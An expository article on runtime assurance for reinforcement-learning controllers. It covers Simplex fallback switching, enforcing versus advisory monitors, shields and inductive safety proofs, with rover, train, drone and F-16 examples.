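# Advisory and enforcing monitors for reinforcement learning with a fallback controller

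## Learned policies, fallback controllers and the two kinds of monitor

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step the controller observes the state of the system it operates, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Control engineers call the operated system the plant; it might be a rover, an aircraft or a set of traffic lights. A policy is a rule for choosing an action a in a state s, written π(a|s), and in current work it is usually a deep neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the return from time t as

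r(t+1) + γ·r(t+2) + γ²·r(t+3) + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A policy of this sort often outperforms a hand-designed controller, but usually nobody can prove that it will behave well in every situation. One solution is to pair it with a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust, and to add monitors that help determine which of the two is in control. Some monitors can take control away from the learned policy, while others only report information, such as an estimate of the policy's confidence. The difference matters once the fallback controller has taken over, because something must then determine whether and when the learned policy regains control.

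Expected return is an average, so a policy can have a high expected return and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. Suppose a simple controller earns 100 in every run. A learned policy earns 110 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and crashes in the remaining one, for a penalty of 1,000. Its average is still about 108.9, so anyone comparing averages would prefer it. Whether one crash in a thousand is tolerable depends on the plant. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at around one in a billion flight hours. Test runs cannot come close to demonstrating a rate that low.

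The policy may also meet states that training rarely or never visited, a mismatch usually called distribution shift. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, list it as a common cause of bad outputs from neural networks. They also list adversarial attacks (small malicious changes to the input) and delays from software optimised for average speed. It can be hard to predict which states will cause trouble. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, in *RADICS*, found that a traffic-light policy failed when they removed most of the cars, which should have made the job easier. They suspect that no amount of extra training would cover every such case.

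### The Simplex architecture

The standard way of handling an untrusted controller predates deep reinforcement learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, described the Simplex architecture, a design from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute that lets factories and defence systems replace control software without shutting down. Their untrusted controller was a new software release that might contain bugs.

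The common safeguard at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and take the majority output. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this blocks upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the rest outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex does not require outputs to agree, so two controllers may differ, as an oxygen mask differs from a pressurised cabin, as long as both meet the same requirements.

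Most of the checks are therefore on the plant. Sha and colleagues divide its states into operational states, mishap states (those that bring damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. A new program first runs without affecting the plant while the system monitors its output, and a trusted safety unit can stand by after the new program takes over. In a demonstration, they invited audience members to insert bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and they reported that control could get better but not worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in chip manufacturing.

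Later papers reduce Simplex to two controllers and a decision module, which reads the monitors and selects the controller whose action reaches the plant. The fallback controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. In an example from Phan and colleagues, a rover's fallback is to brake as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 4 m/s and 2 m/s², this is 4 metres, so the rover is in the recoverable region as long as every obstacle is more than 4 metres away. The decision module switches from the learned policy to the fallback controller (the forward switch) before an action can carry the plant out of this region.

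Engineers normally verify the fallback controller in advance, but some designs don't require this. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) relied instead on checks during operation. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the fallback controller can keep proposing escape trajectories while a monitor checks whether each one is feasible and safe. If the controller fails to find a new one, the plant follows the last trajectory that passed.

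In traditional Simplex, Phan and colleagues write, the fallback controller "remains in control forever" after a switch. Wheatman and colleagues describe the same practice as lasting until someone manually resets the system and re-enables the experimental controller. This is sensible for a software upgrade, because a bug remains until someone fixes it. But a learned policy may fail because of a situation that soon passes, and the plant then finishes its mission under the weaker controller unnecessarily. Later designs avoid this by switching back automatically, but risk doing so too soon.

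### Enforcing and advisory monitors

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 incident that involved both kinds of monitor on one aircraft. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, first "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, flying nearby, called three times over the radio, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

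Auto GCAS contains an enforcing monitor, whose verdict changes which action the plant executes, whatever the pilot or policy in charge proposes. The cockpit warning is an advisory monitor, so its output only informs a decision and cannot by itself lift a safety constraint.

In an automatic system, the advice goes to the decision module instead of a pilot. A low confidence estimate may bring the forward switch earlier, and a high one may allow the return switch. The advice cannot keep the learned policy in control once the enforcing monitor requires the fallback controller. The two kinds of monitor can be distinguished by what happens if the output sticks at its most favourable value. With an advisory monitor, performance suffers and the controllers may swap too often, but the safety constraint still holds, whereas an enforcing monitor no longer provides protection.

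The two labels therefore describe how engineers have connected a signal, and the same confidence estimate can be advisory or enforcing. If the estimate alone decides which controller acts, it is an enforcing monitor, even if it is unreliable.

Computer science makes a similar distinction between runtime verification, which checks a running program against a specification and, in its basic form, ends with a verdict, and runtime enforcement, which also corrects the behaviour. Authors do not keep the two terms strictly apart, so a reader has to check what happens after the verdict. Mehmood and colleagues describe a controller-switching design as a use of runtime verification. Hobbs and colleagues describe their subject as both verification and enforcement, and treat the ability to alter unsafe inputs as its critical feature.

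### Black-box and white-box monitors

What a monitor can observe is a separate matter from what its output can do. A black-box monitor reads the state of the plant, and sometimes the action that the policy proposes, but nothing inside the policy. A white-box monitor also reads the policy's internals, such as the activations of its neural network. All four combinations are possible:

- Black-box and enforcing: Auto GCAS, which compares the aircraft's projected recovery path with the terrain and takes over if the two intersect.
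- Black-box and advisory: the cockpit altitude warning.
- White-box and advisory: a monitor that estimates the policy's confidence and passes the estimate to the decision module, as Wheatman and colleagues propose.
- White-box and enforcing: a safety monitor that forces a switch because of the network's internal activations, an option that Nesti and colleagues mention but did not test.

In the common pairing, the black-box monitor enforces and the white-box monitor advises, for reasons Wheatman and colleagues set out. A black-box monitor registers a problem only when the plant is already in a bad state. A white-box monitor may detect the policy's uncertainty earlier, but it measures only the policy's own expected performance, and it can be wrong about the situation or lag behind a rapid change, so Wheatman and colleagues conclude that it is not sufficient on its own.

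Their decision module accordingly uses confidence only inside a band of "questionable" states. The higher the confidence, the further into the band the learned policy may go, and at the edge of the danger region the fallback controller takes over in any case. (The white-box monitor that they actually built was cruder, and forecast average speeds with a traffic simulation.)

The term "black box" can be confusing because it also describes controllers. Phan and colleagues write that traditional Simplex treats the advanced controller as a black box, and Hobbs and colleagues discuss black-box backup controllers. When applied to a controller, the term means that the design does not depend on the controller's inner workings. It does not indicate what kind of monitor is present.

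### Names in use

Several research communities arrived at much the same arrangement under different names. Even within the Simplex literature, the controllers have many names. For example, Crenshaw (2008), summarising a 2001 paper by Sha, calls them the high-performance and high-assurance control subsystems.

| Name in the literature | What it usually refers to |
|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | The whole arrangement of enforcing monitor, decision module and fallback controller |
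| Safety filter | The same arrangement, viewed as a function that turns a proposed action into a safe one |
| Shield | An enforcing mechanism around a reinforcement learning policy, especially during training |
| Recovery policy | A fallback controller in the form of a policy, often itself a learned one |
| Advanced, primary, neural or AI controller | The learned policy |
| Baseline, backup, safe or recovery controller | The fallback controller |

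A safety filter can adjust the policy's actions instead of switching between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe active set invariance filters, which solve a small optimisation problem at every step. Among the actions that keep the plant within a safe set, the filter picks the action u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared distance from the policy's proposed action u_des. The correction is gradual and fades as the proposals become safe again, so there is no distinct moment at which control returns to the policy. Simplex designs apply one controller or the other, and need one rule for switching to the fallback and another for switching back.

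### When to switch, when to return, and whose word is final

The first decision in a switching design is when to take control away from the learned policy. A missed alarm occurs when the monitor does not trigger before a failure, and a false alarm occurs when it triggers but no failure would have followed. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on the application. With lift doors, a missed alarm can injure someone, while a false alarm makes a passenger take the stairs. On a fighter aircraft, an unnecessary recovery interrupts the mission, so false alarms have to be very rare.

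Systems also differ in when they return control to the learned policy. Hobbs and colleagues call a system unlatched if it returns control as soon as the violation condition clears, and latched if the fallback controller stays in charge until a separate release condition holds. That condition may be that a fixed time has passed, the plant has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has assessed the problem. Unlatched return can cause oscillation, as Wheatman and colleagues describe. The plant enters conditions that the policy was not trained for, and performance falls until the fallback controller takes over. Performance then recovers, the black-box monitor registers a healthy state, and the learned policy resumes control under the same conditions and fails again.

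A minimum dwell time for the fallback controller slows this cycle without removing its cause. Advice is attractive at this point because a healthy plant under the fallback controller is only weak evidence of how the learned policy would perform. A confidence estimate would supply the missing information if it were accurate, but an inaccurate one would restart the cycle.

The remaining decision is which signal should take precedence when they conflict, for example when the plant is close to the edge of the recoverable region but the policy's confidence is high. Nesti and colleagues note that adversarial inputs can make a network produce a wrong output with a very high confidence score. This is a strong reason not to let confidence override a check on the plant's state. In the paired design of Wheatman and colleagues, the enforcing monitor takes precedence.

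A person can still overrule an enforcing monitor. Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and its requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, though it looks odd for a collision avoidance system, was critical to the system's acceptance.

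## Proofs of what an enforcing monitor guarantees

An enforcing monitor can guarantee safety even if nobody understands the learned policy, because the proof uses no facts about the policy's training or network. The proof needs a fallback controller, that controller's recoverable region, and a test that the monitor applies to each proposed action before the plant executes it.

### The recoverable region and the safety induction

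Phan and colleagues model the plant as s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)), so the next state depends only on the present state and action. Let β(s) be the fallback controller's action in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as collisions. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

- R contains no state from U.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R as well.

Because of the second property, R excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a rover driving at top speed towards a wall one centimetre away has not crashed, so its state is not in U. But that state is outside R, because braking can no longer prevent the crash.

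The monitor's test is the forward switching condition, FSC(s, a). It must hold, and so reject the action, whenever f(s, a) lies outside R. It may also reject actions that would have been harmless.

The safety proof is an induction over time steps:

1. The plant starts in R.
2. Suppose the plant is in R at time t, and the learned policy proposes an action a.
3. If FSC(s, a) does not hold, then f(s, a) is in R. The plant executes a and stays in R.
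4. If FSC(s, a) holds, the plant executes β(s) instead, and by the second property it stays in R.
5. Either way the next state is in R, so the same argument applies at time t+1 and at every later step. Since R contains no unsafe state, the plant never reaches one.

No step assumes anything about a, so the argument holds even if the policy is badly trained, broken or malicious. It also holds after the policy regains control, as long as the monitor tests the policy's first action like any other.

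Real plants are rarely this predictable, so Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the guarantee for actions that can have several possible outcomes. The monitor allows the policy's action only if the fallback controller can handle every possible next state.

The guarantee covers only the dangers in U. In a second example from Phan and colleagues, the plant is a diabetes patient with an insulin pump. A controller cannot take back insulin that the pump has already delivered, so the fallback turns the pump off. A state is recoverable if the patient's blood glucose will not fall below 4 mmol/L from there with the pump off. This protects against low glucose but not high glucose, which is also harmful and cannot be corrected by turning off the pump.

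### Computing the switching condition

Phan and colleagues list three ways to build the test:

- Shrink the region. Engineers work out how far any control input could move the state in one time step, and pull the boundary of R inwards by that amount. The fallback controller takes over whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. This is cheap, but it ignores what the policy has proposed, so it also blocks actions that would have steered away from danger.
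- Simulate one step. If the plant is deterministic, the monitor runs a model of it with the proposed action and checks whether the resulting state is in R.
- Compute a reachable set. The monitor calculates all the states that the plant could be in one step later, and rejects the action if any of them is outside R. This also works when disturbances make the next state uncertain.

Their rover uses simulation. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s, brakes at 1.6 m/s², and must stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle. Its 32 distance sensors leave narrow blind spots between them, and the design assumes that an obstacle can protrude into a blind spot by at most 0.01 m. A state is recoverable if the smallest sensor reading is at least the sum of the safe distance, the braking distance and this allowance. At top speed:

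braking distance = v²/(2a) = 0.8²/(2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m

threshold = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m

The fallback controller must therefore take over when the nearest obstacle is closer than 0.41 m. At half the speed, the braking distance drops to 0.05 m and the threshold to 0.26 m.

The monitor applies this threshold to the simulated next state, so it switches slightly before the rover reaches the threshold. At top speed, the rover covers 0.08 m in each 0.1 s time step. If the policy proposes to continue straight towards an obstacle at that speed, the fallback takes over at any distance below 0.49 m. A policy that proposes to brake can stay in control a little longer.

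### Shields

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two positions for a shield. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of the safe actions to choose from, which is also known as masking. A post-shield checks the action the policy chose and corrects it if necessary. Jin and colleagues divide corrections into replacement, which substitutes a safe action, and projection, which active set invariance filters use. Simplex is a form of replacement.

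Engineers can compute a shield for a model with finitely many states by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. The algorithm starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, which contains every state from which some strategy stays safe. The recoverable region is similar but depends on one particular fallback controller. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, wind can push a north-flying drone to the north-east, so some cells near a building are already dangerous.

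Sometimes no action is safe against every possible behaviour of the environment. A probabilistic shield then permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Because of this assumption, the agent's actual risk over h steps can exceed ε. Könighofer and colleagues describe a system in which a risky action fails 10% of the time, with ε = 10% and h = 4. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could still act safely afterwards. But an agent that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

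The guarantee also applies only to the policy and the shield together. Phan and colleagues trained policies to balance an inverted pendulum while the fallback controller replaced every unrecoverable action, and the policies learned from the replacements. They then tested the policies alone from 1,000 starting states. With both learning algorithms they tried, every run ended in an unrecoverable action. Policies trained instead with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions took none in the same test. Training with a shield therefore doesn't justify removing it later, and may make the policy more dependent on it.

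### Monitors from theorem provers

The game method needs a finite list of states, but vehicles move continuously. A theorem prover can handle continuous motion directly. The engineer models the plant with differential equations, models a controller that leaves several choices open, and proves that every permitted sequence of choices is safe. Software then turns the model's conditions into a monitor.

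Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train at position x and speed v that must stop before a point e. At each decision it can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and the next decision comes at most T seconds later. Braking is always allowed. The train may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for the whole interval, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. For instance, a train at 20 m/s that accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and decides once a second needs about 230 m of free track before it may accelerate, although it could stop from its current speed in 200 m. The proof uses the condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which holds at the start and which every permitted choice preserves. The states that satisfy this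 condition correspond to the recoverable region, with full braking as the fallback.

At NASA, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover to verify the Simplex argument in general form, with the untrusted controller as a black box. Their monitor does not watch the plant continuously but samples it at intervals of at most τ. To apply their result to a particular aircraft, an engineer has to prove three things:

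- The aircraft starts in a safe state, and either the monitor's condition holds or the fallback controller can cope.
- Between two checks, the untrusted controller cannot make the aircraft unsafe. If the monitor's condition has failed by the next check, the fallback can still cope.
- From any such state, the fallback controller keeps the aircraft safe.

The second point is the hard one because it must hold for any behaviour of the untrusted controller within its physical limits. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, a drone must keep its distance from another drone in front. The proof required τ to be no longer than the following drone takes to brake from its maximum to its minimum speed. They report that they discovered this requirement only during the verification.

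### Black-Box Simplex

The designs above require someone to prove in advance that the fallback controller works. For nonlinear plants there is no direct method of constructing a fallback with such a proof, and some of the best candidates are neural networks or controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, have the decision module check each of the fallback controller's plans instead:

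1. The learned policy proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with a plan for reaching safety.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the plant stays safe throughout, and also stays safe for ever afterwards if the last command repeats.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in storage. If the decision module rejects the sequence, or runs out of time, the old one stays.
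5. The plant executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the decision module deletes that command.

The induction is now over the stored plan. The system starts with a permanently safe sequence of commands in storage. After the plant executes the first command, the rest of the sequence is still permanently safe, and the decision module replaces it only with another sequence that has passed the check. The plant therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers output.

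A simulation has to stop at some point, so the check must end with an argument about what happens afterwards. For a car, the sequence can end with the vehicle parked at the roadside. In their main case study, Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, which cannot stop. A sequence passes if the aircraft end up flying almost level and the distance between every pair has been growing for several seconds, because they could then fly straight on without meeting. In the first stored plan, all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles. When 15 aircraft crossed the same circle, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, and the minimum allowed was 1,500.

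### Regions that change during operation

Checking complete plans on board takes computing time, and a region fixed in advance must allow for the worst conditions the plant might meet. Recent designs try to avoid both problems by doing the hard proofs beforehand and updating only a few quantities during operation.

In the adaptive shield of Feng and colleagues, the train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The proof covers all values of θ and φ within certain bounds, which the train narrows by measuring its own acceleration. If the train can initially count on braking at only 0.5 m/s², it must allow 400 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², 250 m is enough. The method requires that narrowing the bounds never shrinks the safe region, so new measurements never make the shield reject a state it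 previously accepted.

Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a total allowed chance of error, for example one in a million. A learned component may decide how to divide this total and how to weight the measurements, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could discard the unfavourable ones, which Feng and colleagues compare to p-hacking. This component is only advisory, so a bad choice makes the shield more cautious than it needs to be.

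Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. How well its fallback controller can recover depends on how sharply the path bends. They divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a recoverable region for each, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback controller. During operation, the robot looks up the curvatures ahead and takes the intersection of their regions. This intersection is at least as large as the one for all curvatures, so it can give the learned policy more room.

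The robot also has two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger region and a faster one that recovers sooner. An action passes if either controller could recover from the predicted state. In simulation, this let the robot drift 0.44 m from the path on average before the switch, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the two controllers separately. The gain is modest, but checking both takes almost no time. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a 50 ms control period.

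### What the proofs assume

The induction requires a starting state in the region and four other assumptions: the monitor receives the true state, the model covers everything the plant can do, the fallback controller works, and the check finishes in time. The proof fails if any of them is false.

Suppose first that the rover's sensors overestimate distances by 0.3 m. When they read 0.41 m, the obstacle is 0.11 m away, but the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. It crashes even though the monitor and the fallback controller both worked as designed. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Engineers can estimate a hidden state from past observations, but Phan and colleagues warn that this is error-prone. Some designs therefore add a separate monitor for failed perception.

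An enforcing monitor can fail when its model is incomplete, as the delivery robot shows. Jäger and colleagues first simulated the robot with the equations they had used to compute the regions, and injected a fault that reversed its steering for three seconds. The monitor predicted one step of 0.05 s ahead, and in thousands of runs the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. On the physical robot, the same one-step check failed. With injected faults, the largest deviations were between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the controllers and the curve. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting 10 steps ahead had been enough in a more realistic simulation, but on the physical robot it still failed in two of nine test configurations. With 15 steps, every deviation stayed below 0.69 m. Jäger and colleagues found the number 15 by trial, so this result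 is useful engineering evidence but not part of the proof.

An unproven fallback controller can also break the guarantee. Mehmood and colleagues took neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft and applied them to three F-16s flying towards the same point. Two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, and pilots would count anything under 500 feet as a near collision. In traditional Simplex, such a failure breaks step 4 of the induction, because the fallback's action no longer keeps the plant in a safe region. When Black-Box Simplex checked the same networks' plans, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet.

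If the rover's check hangs for one second while the learned policy keeps driving at top speed, the rover covers 0.8 m, almost twice the threshold of 0.41 m. The monitor must therefore treat a late check as a failed one. If the fallback controller takes over at the deadline, the plant is still in R and the induction continues. Black-Box Simplex achieves the same with its stored plan, so a slow computer makes the system more cautious without making it less safe.

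### Conservatism

A monitor has to reject every action that it cannot show to be safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. The rover's rule uses the smallest sensor reading in any direction, although the rover can only move forwards, so a wall beside it counts as much as a wall in front. The rover is 0.2 m wide, but it needs a gap of 0.2 + 2 × 0.41 = 1.02 m to pass between two obstacles at top speed without a switch to the fallback controller. Even at very low speed, it needs 0.62 m.

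A monitor can be perfectly safe by rejecting everything, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. Under this theorem, the learned policy keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components fall short of this ideal, so the learned policy loses control unnecessarily.

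How much enforcement reduces performance depends on the design. When Mehmood and colleagues simulated four aircraft, the collision-avoidance networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them get as close as 1,600 feet, still above the minimum allowed, so they could fly much closer to their intended routes. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in wind, with shields that allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. The zero-risk shield forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields let it fly between the buildings, and with either one it learned faster and received more reward than with no shield.

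Engineers often try to limit a monitor's effect on performance by having it intervene only at the last moment. Jin and colleagues note that this can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or leave a robot stuck, unable to complete its task. The safety theorem alone does not rule out such behaviour, because a robot can switch controllers at the boundary indefinitely without entering an unsafe state. Jin and colleagues' shield looks several steps ahead and uses a simulation to choose the safe action that best serves the task.

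## Proofs about giving control back on advice

The inductive safety proof still holds when control returns to the policy only if the policy's first action is recoverable, as every later action must be. Some switching rules check that first action, while others return control only under a condition that makes this check unnecessary. How a rule handles the first action also determines where engineers can add a confidence estimate without making safety depend on it.

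### The return condition

In the Neural Simplex Architecture, Phan and colleagues pair the forward switching condition FSC(s, a) with a return condition RSC(s), short for reverse switching condition. At each time step, the decision module applies one of three cases:

- If the learned policy was in charge and FSC(s, a) holds for its proposed action a, the fallback controller takes over.
- If the fallback controller was in charge and RSC(s) holds, the learned policy takes over.
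- Otherwise, the same controller stays in charge.

The first case applies only if the policy was already in control. In the step where control returns to the policy, the second case applies, so the plant executes the policy's action and FSC is not tested.

One untested action can break the guarantee. Suppose the rover has braked to a halt with a smallest sensor reading of 0.22 m, and its engineers have chosen "the rover is stationary" as the return condition. A stationary rover needs only 0.21 m, so the state is recoverable. The policy takes over and accelerates towards the obstacle at 1.6 m/s². After one step of 0.1 s, the rover has moved 0.008 m and reached 0.16 m/s. Its smallest reading is now 0.212 m, but at this speed it needs 0.218 m. The decision module tests FSC again in the next step, but by then the plant has left the recoverable region and the induction no longer applies.

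Phan and colleagues rule this out with a requirement that links the two conditions:

RSC(s) ⇒ ¬FSC(s, a) for every state s and action a

If the return condition holds, the forward condition must be false, so any first action the policy takes will keep the plant in the recoverable region. They also write that the choice of return condition "does not affect safety", but this is true only of conditions that meet the requirement, and the condition "the rover is stationary" does not meet it.

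It is easy to miss the requirement. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, protect a learned voltage controller in a small power grid. Their proof uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the state that is negative in unsafe states and non-negative elsewhere, and that the fallback controller provably keeps from turning negative. They use the same three cases as Phan and colleagues, and control returns when

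h(x) ≥ m·η·|ḣ(x)|

where η is the control period, ḣ is the rate at which h is changing, and m is a number of steps. (A second condition keeps the state well inside its operating limits.) If h went on changing at its present rate, it would stay non-negative for at least m steps. But the policy's proposed action is not an input to this condition, and that action may change h much faster.

In an invented example, h is 0.2, its present rate is 0.3 per second, η is 0.1 s and m is 5. The right-hand side is 0.15, which is below h, so control returns to the policy. If the policy's first action makes h fall at 3 per second, h is −0.1 one step later and the plant is unsafe. Damare and colleagues call their condition heuristic and say that it does not affect safety, but their decision logic, as printed, does not check this first action. They mention a stricter version that uses the fastest possible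 change in h, but warn that it might leave the fallback controller in charge for longer than desired.

A simpler remedy is to test the policy's action at every step, whichever controller was in control before. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this for a delivery robot. The learned policy acts only if its action keeps the predicted next state inside the fallback controller's safe region and a minimum time has passed since the forward switch. The extra test takes little computation, and with it in place, the rest of the return condition can be anything.

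### Advice that can only restrict

This freedom is what makes room for advice. Let L stand for "the confidence estimate is low", however the system computes it. One way to connect the estimate is:

forward switch if FSC(s, a) or L

return switch if RSC(s) and not L

The forward switch still happens whenever FSC holds. Whenever control returns, RSC holds, so FSC is false. The induction uses no property of L, so it holds even if L is random. A wrong estimate changes only how much of the time the fallback controller runs.

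The opposite connection looks similar:

forward switch if FSC(s, a) and L

return switch if RSC(s) or not L

Now a high estimate can keep the policy in charge even though its action is unrecoverable, or return control to it in a state where the return condition fails. Repairing the proof would require showing that the estimate is low whenever FSC holds, in every state the plant can reach, including those that training never covered. This is the same kind of requirement as before, but it now concerns the output of a statistical model instead of a distance to an obstacle.

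As a general rule, advice may bring the forward switch earlier or delay the return switch, because wrong advice then reduces performance but not safety. If advice alone can authorise a return or extend the policy's control, safety depends on the advice being right.

| Arrangement | Confidence falsely high | Confidence falsely low |
|---|---|---|
| Advice can only restrict the learned policy | The policy returns as soon as the enforcing conditions allow, and the controllers may oscillate. Safety holds. | The forward switch comes early and the return late or never. Performance falls towards that of the fallback controller. Safety holds. |
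| Advice can authorise a return or extend the policy's control | The policy may execute an unrecoverable action. Safety can fail. | The fallback controller acts more than necessary. Safety holds. |
| The fallback controller never hands back | The estimate cannot bring the policy back. Safety holds if the enforcing monitor still controls the forward switch. | If low confidence can trigger the forward switch, a single false reading ends the policy's control for the rest of the mission. Safety holds. |

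In the first arrangement, an estimate stuck at "low" produces the same behaviour as a fallback controller that never hands back control. Engineers can therefore choose the confidence threshold based only on its effect on performance. In the second arrangement, they also have to keep the rate of falsely high estimates below the accident rate the plant allows.

"Safety" here still means avoiding the set U of unsafe states, so falsely low confidence can look less harmful than it is. In the insulin pump example, a confidence estimate that is wrongly low for hours keeps the pump off for hours. The proof still holds as the patient's glucose climbs to dangerous levels, because it covers only low blood glucose. The rule protects people only if the fallback controller is acceptable for as long as the advice might keep it in control.

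### Look-ahead and distance

Returning control to the policy is safe if the policy's first action is recoverable. However, a return condition that required only this would let the controllers swap every few steps, so Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions.

The first is a look-ahead simulation. While the fallback controller is still in charge, the decision module simulates the plant under the learned policy for T further time steps, and returns control only if FSC stays false throughout:

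RSC(s₀) = ¬FSC(s₀, π(s₀)) ∧ ¬FSC(s₁, π(s₁)) ∧ … ∧ ¬FSC(s_T, π(s_T))

Here s₀ is the present state and s₁ to s_T are the simulated states. Phan and colleagues used this for the insulin pump, with T = 10, and for an inverted pendulum. It tests the policy itself, which matters because a healthy plant under the fallback controller is weak evidence about the policy.

Only the first term matters for safety. The other terms are advice because they predict how soon the policy would lose control again. Since the terms are joined by "and", the advice can only prevent a return of control that the first term would allow. The predictions can also be wrong. For example, if the model leaves out whatever caused the first switch, the simulated run goes well and control returns too soon.

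The first term tests only the action π(s₀), although the requirement covers every action. This is enough if the policy always proposes the same action in the same state. A policy that samples its actions might draw a different one when it takes over, so the decision module would need to test the action actually drawn.

The second proposal is to return control when the plant is far enough from the boundary where forward switches occur. In symbols, the return condition should be

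inf { d(s, s′) : FSC(s′, π(s′)) } > ε

where d measures the distance between two states and ε is the required margin. The infimum is the distance to the nearest state in which the policy would lose control. Phan and colleagues print a supremum, the distance to the farthest such state, and Phan and colleagues repeat it in the conference version of the paper. This must be a slip, because a rover about to hit one wall would pass the printed test as long as another wall stood far enough away. Their accompanying diagram and the condition they give for the rover both match the infimum.

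That condition extends the 0.41 m threshold for the forward switch. Phan and colleagues require room for m = 5 further steps at top speed, on top of the safe distance, the full braking distance and the allowance for blind spots:

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 m

Control returns once the smallest sensor reading is at least 0.81 m. According to Phan and colleagues, this threshold ensures that FSC stays false for the next m − 1 = 4 steps whatever the policy proposes, so it also meets the safety requirement. They report that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact margin or look-ahead length.

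The larger threshold can keep the policy from regaining control in tight spaces. The rover is 0.2 m wide, and at top speed the policy can drive it through a gap of 1.02 m, but the policy can regain control only where the gap is at least 0.2 + 2 × 0.81 = 1.82 m. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a single forward switch therefore leaves the fallback controller in charge until the rover reaches the end.

The fallback controller must also be able to reach a state where the return condition holds. If it only braked, the rover would stop in front of the obstacle and the reading would never rise to 0.81 m. Phan and colleagues built one that stops the rover, picks a safe heading at random, turns, and drives until the return condition holds. If FSC becomes true on the way, the controller starts again.

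### SOTER's reachability test

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robot software, makes this second duty of the fallback controller an explicit requirement. Its main example is a surveillance drone. On a circuit of waypoints, a drone's standard autopilot overshot at high speed and hit obstacles, but it flew well for most of the mission. With a fallback controller that never handed back control, the drone would have lost the benefit of that good flying because of a few bad manoeuvres.

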